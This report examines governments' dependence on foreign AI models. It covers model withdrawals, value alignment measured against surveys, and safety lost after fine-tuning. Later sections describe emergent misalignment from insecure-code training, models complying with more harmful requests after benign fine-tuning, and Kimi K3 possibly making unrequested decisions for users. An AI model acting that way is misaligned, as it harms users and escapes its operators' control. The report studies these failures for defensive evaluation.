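Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, so one foreign government had some ability to check them. That ability did not let Britain keep the model or its original behavior. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards.

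Anthropic said it changed a filter, not the model's weights. The change made the model refuse more requests related to hacking, which many allied governments might welcome. Nothing in the episode shows that the US government asked for different answers about history, religion or a disputed border. Still, within three weeks of one government raising a concern, Anthropic had changed how its model responded to users in every country. A government that relies on a hosted model cannot reliably prevent such changes, even if it never loses access.

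### Would holding the weights have helped?

A French ministry running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access, and the model would have behaved as before, because the American order could not have deleted that copy or added a classifier to it. A government can still ban the use of open models in its own territory, so the think tank CEPA overstates the case when it writes that "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on using them. But that government would have much less power over copies that foreign governments already hold.

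The outage was a weaker argument for giving up hosted models altogether. Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 remained available, and Fable was gone for about 19 days, or 5% of a year. Suppose a hosted model is worth h to a government over a full year, an open one is worth o, and the hosted model is unavailable for a fraction f of the year. Using the hosted model and switching to the open one during an outage is worth

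(1 − f)·h + f·o.

If h is 100, o is 80 and f is 5%, this comes to 99. The hosted model alone is worth 95 and the open model alone 80. The open model alone is worth more than the hosted model alone only if the outage lasts more than 20% of the year, or 73 days. This calculation leaves out running costs and the damage a sudden interruption could do, for instance to an emergency service. It also assumes that the government cares only about usefulness, not about its chatbot's answers on national history.

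Open models were further behind at hacking, the ability that had worried the US government. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own code through 41 known browser-engine flaws | Succeeded on none | Succeeded on 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
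| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same performance. Still, a cyber agency that replaced Mythos with Kimi K3 would probably have lost a lot of capability. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report does not contradict this, because that exploit was a single, fairly simple case.

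Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in these tests, so a government that offered it to the public would have to do the filtering that Anthropic did for Fable's users. In return, the government would decide what to block instead of Anthropic.

Running a model this large is expensive. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a 2-terabyte drive, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. A government without those chips would have to rent them, perhaps from an American cloud company.

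The supply of new models is another weakness. China could stop its companies from releasing future weights, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The limits Washington was considering on Chinese open models would also threaten the supply.

### Planning for the next interruption

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to encourage organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to have an open-weight model as a fallback. They say an organization should keep the fallback's weights and the machines to run it, and regularly practice switching to it. They also recommend that customers, where they can, negotiate contracts that require notice before a supplier withdraws a model.

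They estimate that a country would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the machines to run open or licensed models in sensitive public services. Fine-tuning a national model would cost a few million dollars more. They consider this feasible for many countries that could never afford to train a leading model. The United States has adopted a similar policy. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

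The plan also includes diplomacy, because an open model cannot fully replace the best hosted ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Promises of access may therefore reassure allies less than American officials expect.

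One objection is that controls on software tend to fail. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread anyway, and the government had largely abandoned the effort by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that even a control that eventually fails could leave a country without the best models for months or years.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one had 18 months earlier. Critics could still say that AI's hacking ability may level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer, but Woodward and Rogoyski think it would be unwise to plan on that.

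The June order may also be an exception. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalizing from one case, but expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The limits on GPT-5.6, imposed two weeks later, support that prediction. The order's quick reversal is evidence against it, because it suggests a long ban would have hurt the United States as well.

Another problem with their advice on suppliers is that they use "producer states" to mean the United States and China, so a ministry that followed it literally would add a Chinese supplier to its American one. France's Mistral is an obvious alternative, though its models are less capable.

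Whichever replacement the ministry chose, its chatbot could stay online during an outage but start giving different answers, for example about Dokdo. A drill that checked only whether the chatbot still responded would not detect the change.

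## Experiments on changing a model's values

A government can detect a change in a model's answers only if it has measured them beforehand. It can compare answers about a border dispute with its official position. Values are harder to check, because citizens disagree about religion, family and authority. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with the results of large surveys. They have used this method to test whether a model's answers resemble those of people in the country that made it, and whether training or prompting can make them more similar.

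### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

Most of these studies rely on the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have questioned people about religion, politics, work and family since 1981. The latest round ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered more than 60 countries. To compare a model with a country's respondents, researchers typically ask the model a survey question many times and count how often it picks each option. Some instead ask it to state the percentages directly. Both methods measure opinions rather than knowledge of a country's holidays or idioms, which other tests cover.

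The usual way to compare the model's percentages with people's is the normalized Wasserstein distance. Number the K answer options in order. Let F(k) be the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and G(k) the same share for the model's answers. The distance is

D = [|F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(K−1) − G(K−1)|] / (K − 1).

The sum is at most K − 1, so D ranges from 0, when the percentages match exactly, to 1, when all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's are at the other.

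Suppose interviewers ask how important religion is, and researchers put the same question to two models:

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Rather important | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Not very important | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Not at all important | 5% | 5% | 45% |

Both models fall 40 percentage points short on "very important". Model A puts those answers in the next category, so only the first of the three gaps is above zero, and D = (0.4 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.13. Model B puts them at the opposite end, so all three gaps are 0.4, and D = 1.2/3 = 0.40. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

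### No advantage at home

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used this distance to test three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Alibaba's Qwen3 from China. They chose one survey question, "How important is God in your life?", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.7 in the United States and 6.4 in Slovakia, which they used in place of Poland because Poland did not take part in the latest round.

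The researchers described 63 kinds of people, or personas, by country, sex, age and education. One was an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered 100 times as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real respondents who fit the description. The average distances were:

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
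| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models gave answers closest to those of its home country. Qwen's answers were furthest from China's because it mostly answered 7 or 8, even when playing personas whose real counterparts mostly answered 1 or 2.

Comparing a model's distance from different countries can mislead, however, because some countries are easier to match than others. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be only (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.2 away from them. Slovak and American answers were much more spread out. Comparing the three models within one country is fairer. Of the three, Bielik is closest to Slovakia, but it is also closest to China and the United States, so its lead in Slovakia is not much evidence of a Central European character.

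The figure of 0.199 is doubtful because Czolgowski and Iyasele describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona. A model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47 from a population whose average is 2.8, so either the description or the figure is probably wrong.

A broader study also found that Chinese models were no closer to Chinese opinion than an American one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with the World Values Survey on 144 questions. In English, the distance from Chinese opinion was 0.165 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.173 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.183 for DeepSeek-R1. All three came closer when asked in Chinese, but GPT-5 was still the closest.

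The differences are small, and the survey does not test for political censorship. But if building a model at home "codifies" a society's culture, as Huang told the summit in Dubai, DeepSeek should have been closer to Chinese opinion than an American model was.

Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that Qwen's later training is responsible. People who rate answers may prefer ones that are respectful about religion, and training on their ratings would push the model away from the low numbers most Chinese respondents gave. The researchers did not test this explanation.

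### What fine-tuning moved

Czolgowski and Iyasele next tried to correct the models' worst errors. The five personas on which Bielik did worst were all American. Among real American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, 37% answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time when given that persona.

The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 examples, the five groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions on subjects such as politics, economics and family. They left out every question about religion so that Bielik could not simply memorize the right answer. Training a low-rank add-on took less than 14 minutes on one chip.

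It worked for all five groups. The distance for the men aged 30 to 49 fell from 0.365 to 0.289, and the average reduction was 16.8%. But the training also changed Bielik's answers as everyone else:

| Personas | Number | Average change in distance | Closer | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, used in training | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Other American | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
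| Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |

Across all 63 personas, the average distance rose by about 0.013. The average for the five worst personas rose from 0.342 to 0.375, and Bielik's five worst were now all Chinese and over 50. The distance for the worst persona, men aged 65 and over with little education, rose from about 0.125 to 0.439, which was larger than any persona's distance before the training.

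Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the add-on pushed Bielik's answers up the scale for everyone. This helped with Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, and hurt with the Chinese.

The result for the other Americans should matter more to a Polish ministry than how well its model imitates elderly Chinese men. Half of those Americans ended up further from the model, even though the training data came from their own country. If a national program fine-tuned a model on the majority's views, the same could happen to a minority in that country, and the national average might not show it.

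The same method failed on Qwen. The researchers trained it on 1,003 answers from its five worst groups, all Chinese, and the distance grew for four of them. The average increase was 13.9%, but with only five groups, this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen's answers improved by 13.5% when it responded as Americans.

The researchers think Qwen may have been too small to learn the pattern, since it has 4 billion weights and Bielik has 11 billion. Another possible explanation for both results is that the training mostly taught the models to pick higher numbers, which happened to match religious Americans' answers. Bielik moved toward higher numbers after training on American answers, and Qwen did the same after training on Chinese answers, at least for the persona it did worst on.

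The experiment was also limited to one survey question, one wording of the prompt, and models of at most 12 billion weights. The researchers did not train Bielik on Slovak answers, which would have come closest to what a Polish program would want. Bielik comes from SpeakLeash, an open-source community that builds Polish-language technology, so the model's distance from Slovak opinion is weak evidence of what a government could achieve if it set out to match its citizens' values.

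The results show that a small amount of data can change a model's answers, but that the change is difficult to confine. A thousand examples were enough to change answers on a subject the training data had left out. A government that retrains a model on one issue therefore needs to test it again on other issues, and on separate groups of citizens.

### Training on people's preferences

Rather than train on survey answers, developers usually show people several responses to the same request and train the model toward the ones people prefer. A government could do this with its own citizens, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the process can fail before anyone states a preference.

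The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had selected the answers to reflect different values. For example, one answer to someone grieving might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

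People within every country disagreed widely, but the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. In English, almost all of them leaned toward secular answers that stressed individual freedom, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This causes a problem when models write the answers people vote on. If all four options are secular, someone who wants a religious answer can't choose one. In 60–80% of cases, four ordinary answers from a model did not include one that leaned toward tradition, or one that put security before self-expression.

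Zhang and colleagues then trained two Llama models to favor particular values. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and trained on those, the success rate rose to about 70–90%. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, and it agreed with human labels only 78–86% of the time. Still, the judge's errors probably don't explain such a large improvement.

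A program that collects citizens' votes on answers from Llama or Qwen could therefore spend a lot of money and learn little about what its citizens want. Fixing this problem costs little, and the program can do it with a model that someone else built.

### Doing it with a prompt

An operator can also try to move a model's answers without any training, by naming a country or using its language. Liu and colleagues tested both. Their averages over eight models, converted to distances, were:

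| Prompt | Distance from China | Distance from Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| Local language only | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| English, model told to answer as a member of the country | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| Local language and country | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| Both, plus five real survey results from the country | 0.123 | 0.110 |

Naming the country in its own language cut the distance by about a quarter, or about a third with five real results as examples. Fine-tuning had cut Bielik's distance by 16.8% for the groups it targeted. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think fine-tuning is stronger.

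A newer study was less encouraging. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the same survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They tried four kinds of prompt and measured how much closer each one brought the model to people's answers than its default answer in English:

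| Model | Local language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. The studies probably disagree partly because they collected answers differently. Liu and colleagues had models estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, while Wedgwood and colleagues took a single answer, which cannot exactly match a divided population. Liu and colleagues also limited their language test to countries where interviewers had used only one language. Wedgwood and colleagues included Arabic and Spanish, which give a model less information about which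 country is meant.

For three of the four models, the most effective prompt was a request to predict someone else's answer. GPT-5.4's distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But a public chatbot has to answer citizens directly, and the prompt closest to that situation, in which the user mentions a country, had much less effect. GPT-5.4 can evidently predict what Egyptians would say without giving the same answer when an Egyptian asks.

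Prompts also worked better for some subjects and countries than others. The models adjusted well on religion, and fairly well on gender roles and work. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, subjects a government might care about more. GPT-5.4, for instance, missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. Prompts for Jordan, Egypt, India and China brought large gains, while those for Britain, Canada and the United States brought small ones or none, perhaps because the models' default answers were already close to opinion there.

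Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When asked to predict a local person's answer, none of them improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais moved away from Arab opinion. However, the scores measure improvement over each model's own English answers, so a local model that started out close to its home population would have less room to improve. The local models are also much smaller, so the comparison does not separate the effect of origin from that of size.

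### What owning the weights adds

If a sentence in the prompt changes a model's values about as much as fine-tuning does, a government does not need to build a model to set those values. It may not even need the weights, because it can put the same sentence in the system message of a hosted model, as long as the supplier's rules allow it.

Holding the weights matters more for keeping the result. The differences between the four models in the table suggest that a prompt that brings one version of a model closer to public opinion may have little effect on the next. A ministry that runs its own copy can choose when to switch versions.

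Testing each new version of a model takes little computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele put 18,900 questions to their three models in less than an hour on one chip.

Prompting can also bring a downloaded model closer to a country's public opinion. When the prompt was in Chinese, named the country and included five real survey results, DeepSeek-R1's distance from Chinese opinion fell from 0.183 to 0.102, and GPT-5's fell from 0.165 to 0.096. DeepSeek-R1 ended up almost as close as GPT-5, and because its weights are open, a government could keep the same version for as long as it wanted.

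On this evidence, the least expensive way to set and keep a model's general values is to download a good open-weight model and write a careful prompt. Pretraining from scratch may have other benefits, but none of these experiments shows that it brings a model closer to a nation's values. They don't rule it out either, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical models on different countries' texts and compared them in this way.

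### Whose values?

All of these experiments start with a population whose answers the model should match. A government has to choose that population, and country is only one way to define it.

There is good evidence that a person's country is related to how closely their survey answers match a model's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the European Social Survey to compare ten models with about 50,000 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers measured how closely each person's answers matched each model's, then tried to predict the match from facts about the person. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 other factors combined, including income, education and religion. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences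 in the countries' social makeup.

The other factors also mattered, and predictions were best when the researchers used all of them together with country. Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models, while Muslims and Orthodox Christians were further away. On 21 questions about abstract values, country explained much less for most of the models, so how strongly people's values seem tied to their country depends on which questions a researcher asks.

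In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in Asia. They built the Re3Culture dataset from the responses of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore (the paper's tables list 924). Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values, responded to concrete situations, and ranked the values that had guided their responses.

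On one of the questionnaires, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Which Koreans are surveyed could therefore matter almost as much as whether the people surveyed are Korean or Japanese.

The figures may look closer than they should for two reasons. Small groups differ partly by chance, although Yao and colleagues found that a single demographic group represented its culture less well than a random sample did. Three of the four cultures also share a Confucian heritage, so a comparison with Sweden or Nigeria would probably have shown a wider gap between cultures.

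The questionnaires also poorly predicted which values people would put first in practice. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values, such as conformity and independence, and checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted which one would rank higher in a given situation. It did so 53% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Part of the reason is that priorities depend on the subject. Participants put conformity ahead of independence on questions of law and rights, but independence far ahead on personal life choices. An AI model sorted the values participants had selected into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the score. Even so, a model that matched the World Values Survey perfectly could give advice that most citizens would find strange.

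Asking people to vote on a chatbot's answers has the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues examined earlier votes of this kind, from conversations about values and controversial subjects. When people explained their votes, only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 56% mentioned how helpful it was, so a model trained on these votes would mostly learn to be helpful.

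People also distinguish between what they believe and what they think their society expects. Asked whether a person should avoid the spotlight, a participant in Singapore ranked modesty first when answering for the community but rewarding competence first when answering personally. Both answers are honest, and a national model could follow either one. When Yao and colleagues had language models imitate members of each culture, the models' answers were nearly always closer to what people thought society expected. Governments that use AI to simulate their citizens instead of asking them may therefore learn more about social expectations than about what citizens personally believe.

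No measurement can show which of these targets is right. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on the question about God and half answers 10. A model that always answers 1 has a distance of 0.5 from the population. A model that always answers 10 has the same distance, as does one that always answers 5, an answer nobody in the country gave. To reach 0, a model must answer 1 half the time and 10 the other half, so citizens who ask the same question get opposite answers at random. A ministry cannot use the formula to decide whether the chatbot should side with one half, give a middle answer, answer at random or describe the disagreement. Engineers need that political choice before they can choose training data or write a prompt.

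Matching public opinion may not be the right aim. Wedgwood and colleagues warn against treating survey results as a social ideal. For example, the European Social Survey includes a question on whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt children as straight couples. If a country's law grants this right but most people oppose it, the government would have to decide whether its chatbot should reflect the law, the majority or neither.

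Some governments write the values they want into a charter instead of using surveys. An official position makes the target clear, but governments have one on relatively few subjects. South Korea, for example, has a position on Dokdo but not on how much a grown child owes an aging parent. Yet family was among the subjects that participants in all four cultures most often chose as revealing their values.

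## Experiments on safety after fine-tuning

Training the Polish model Bielik on American survey answers also changed the answers it gave when playing Chinese personas. Fine-tuning can similarly have unintended effects on safety. A government that adapts a foreign model to its national language may make it more willing to help with harmful requests, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

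### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

During fine-tuning, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, for example by training it on such requests paired with refusals. This adjusts the same weights that the model uses for translation, history and everything else, so anyone who trains the model further may partly undo the refusal training.

A little calculus shows how. For any set of examples, the gradient g is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest. Training on new examples moves the weights a small step of size η the opposite way, by −η·g_new. The model's error on refusals then changes by about

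−η (g_new · g_refusal).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the step also improves refusals, but if they point in opposing directions, refusals get worse. Ordinary fine-tuning tracks only the error on the new examples, so the developer sees the model improving at its new task but not that its refusals have changed.

Researchers first found in 2023 and 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary instructions. Training on grade-school math problems had a similar effect on Llama 2. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that 100 harmless examples can be enough to cause this effect, and notes that tools that screen data for toxic text cannot catch such examples.

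*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) may overstate the case in treating the loss of safety as a structural property of fine-tuning itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on two sets of about 14,600 questions and answers, then repeated the training with answers the model had written. Training on its own answers reduced safety far less, and on one set it improved safety at first. In terms of the formula, g_new is small when the model already tends to give the answers in the data. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from new material, which is what a national program is meant to add.

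### The same data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of language adaptation in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with the help of an AI model, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Chinese and Irish. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on this data, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights each.

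The researchers fine-tuned each of the six models separately in nine languages, using three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training) and two lengths of training for each language. This produced 324 fine-tuned models. Including 27 more fine-tuned with gentler settings and the six originals, they compared 357 models.

They gave each one 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language of its training. Native speakers had checked the translated requests. An AI judge then decided whether each answer helped with the request. These are the compliance rates for the smallest models after one pass through the data:

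| Model | Trained in | English test, before → after | Test in training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
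| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma became much less safe after training in every language except Irish. Llama's result depended on the test. After training in Hindi, it helped with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi.

By contrast, training the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, in languages other than English generally made it refuse more in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A Brazilian ministry that relied on the usual English test could have concluded that its new model was at least as safe as the original.

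Qwen's lower compliance rates may be a sign of damage rather than improvement. The smallest Qwen model also answered fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that it had become worse at answering anything. When the researchers trained models for five passes, compliance often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. A ministry should therefore check that a model with a low compliance rate still answers ordinary questions.

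Part of the increase elsewhere may have a less worrying explanation. Most models started with lower compliance in other languages than in English, perhaps because they were not good enough at those languages to give useful harmful answers. If so, learning the language better would raise compliance without weakening the tendency to refuse. This can't explain why training in Portuguese or Hindi also made Gemma 1B and Llama 1B less safe in English.

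The researchers found no consistent link between safety and general ability. On a short exam covering many subjects, Gemma 1B tended to do better as it became less safe, while Llama 1B did worse. Good exam results after fine-tuning are therefore a poor indicator of whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

The amount of change inside the models also did not predict how much their compliance changed. For each model, Hawkins and colleagues subtracted the average internal state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and measured how far this difference moved during training. Training in English moved it furthest in five of the six models, but often changed compliance least. They did not find an internal measurement that could replace testing the models' answers.

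The training settings were fairly strong, but gentler ones also raised Gemma 1B's compliance, from about 17% to about 43% on both the Portuguese and the Hindi test. The bigger uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. The researchers ran only a limited trial, in English and Hindi, on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Llama again became less safe in English, and Qwen refused more. Many national models are several times larger than these.

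### Scores that depend on luck

Safety test results are less certain after fine-tuning, even when the test is in the right language. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 versions of two models, repeating each fine-tuning setup five times with different random seeds, and tested them on the same 440 English requests. In the most extreme case, two versions of Llama trained with identical data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40.

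Scores also varied across repeated tests of the same model, and more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Every recipe that used the original answers made the models less safe on average. The size of that decline is less certain than the spread in scores, because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions that were only pretrained.

A compliance rate also doesn't distinguish mild answers from vicious ones. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of the models' answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average, and some were highly toxic. The toxicity of Llama's answers changed little, although the model complied more often.

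A ministry that compares two training recipes on one run each could therefore choose the worse one by chance. It needs several runs of each recipe to compare them, and it also needs to test the version it will release, since that version could be less safe than other runs of the same recipe.

### When the training data contain bad examples

The damage can be broader if some of the training examples are bad. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

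Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced emergent misalignment in open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights, larger than those in the language study. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code and bad advice about medicine, money and sports, then asked them 822 questions from real chatbot users. The more closely a question resembled the training data, as measured inside the original model, the more malicious the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The AI judge that scored malice agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.6).

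This makes the effect partly predictable, so a program could test the subjects closest to its training data first. But the form of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misconduct by about half on average.

A national program could easily train on bad medical advice by accident if it collects text from local health forums. Less obviously harmful data can also cause the problem. Researchers produce the problem with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and a filter for dangerous content would probably let that dataset through.

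Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had suggested that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the damage. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, so governments should not assume the damage is easy to reverse.

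Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately. Models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways, so a ministry that saw only the overall score would not know which kinds of misconduct its model was prone to.

### What a base model's safety tests can tell a government

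Developers usually publish a model card, which describes a model and its test results. A card for Gemma or Llama covers the version that Google or Meta released. Once a national program has fine-tuned that version, the safety results on the card no longer describe the model that citizens use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives" and proposes a checklist that includes testing changed models for lost safety and comparing the results with the base model.

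Base models' original results are still a useful starting point, and some of these models have weak safeguards even before fine-tuning. For example, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks in July 2026 hacking tests by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its weights are available under a custom license, according to TechInformed, so governments can build on it.

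The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. It did not compare refusals because the American models ran without their outer safeguards. A Just Security commentary critical of Chinese models gives a more direct comparison, citing CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

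Kimi K3 did much better in ordinary conversation. In tests reported in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a competing family of open models, it refused 96% of harmful requests specific to the United Arab Emirates. The largest K2-Horizon model refused 99.5%, and the report suggests that Kimi missed some harmful requests because it lacked the local context. Kimi also scored 0.975 out of 1 on safety over several turns of conversation, slightly ahead of K2-Horizon. A model can evidently refuse harmful requests in a chat and still carry out hacking tasks as an agent, so a government needs to test a model in the kind of use it plans.

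It also needs to test for harmful actions that nobody requested. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises operators to set explicit limits when the model must stay within defined boundaries.

### Repairing the weights

A program can try to preserve a model's refusals while training it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats their loss as a form of forgetting and adapts methods designed to keep old skills during new training. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that further safety training in several languages made a model safer than the original while changing only a small share of its weights.

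A government that receives an already fine-tuned model may not have the data or budget for this. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology propose a small add-on that strengthens refusals without further training. They compare a base model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates them, and use it to build the add-on. This takes one or two minutes on a single chip for models of 1 to 2 billion weights. The same add-on works on other fine-tunes of that base model, and an operator can remove it.

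They tested it on publicly available models with 15 benchmarks, which they combined into four scores from 0 to 100. Higher is better on all four:

| Score | Llama 3.2 1B: original | Fine-tunes | With patch | Qwen3 1.7B: original | Fine-tunes | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing to help with hacking | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
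| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The Llama fine-tunes had lost an average of 4.9 points on refusing harmful requests, and the patch added 8.5, which put them above the original. But one of the eight "fine-tunes" was the pretrained-only model, which never had the original's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss from fine-tuning is about 3.1 points. The Qwen fine-tunes had not lost any points on refusing harmful requests. Their main problem was that they refused far more harmless requests, and the patch made that slightly worse.

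The averages also obscure failures, such as three Llama fine-tunes whose overall scores fell after the patch. Before the patch, one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, was 6.2 points safer than the original model, so a ministry that applied the patch without testing it first could have made a good model worse. On fine-tunes of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patch raised scores for refusing harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered scores for answering harmless ones by 7.6 points.

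The scores are rough. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Using a single judge could turn some of the measured safety gains into losses. The researchers tested the patch on different questions from those used to build it, but both sets came from the same benchmarks, and they did not try jailbreaks designed to defeat it. The results support using such a patch as a quick improvement, followed by new tests, but they do not show that it would stop a user determined to get around it.

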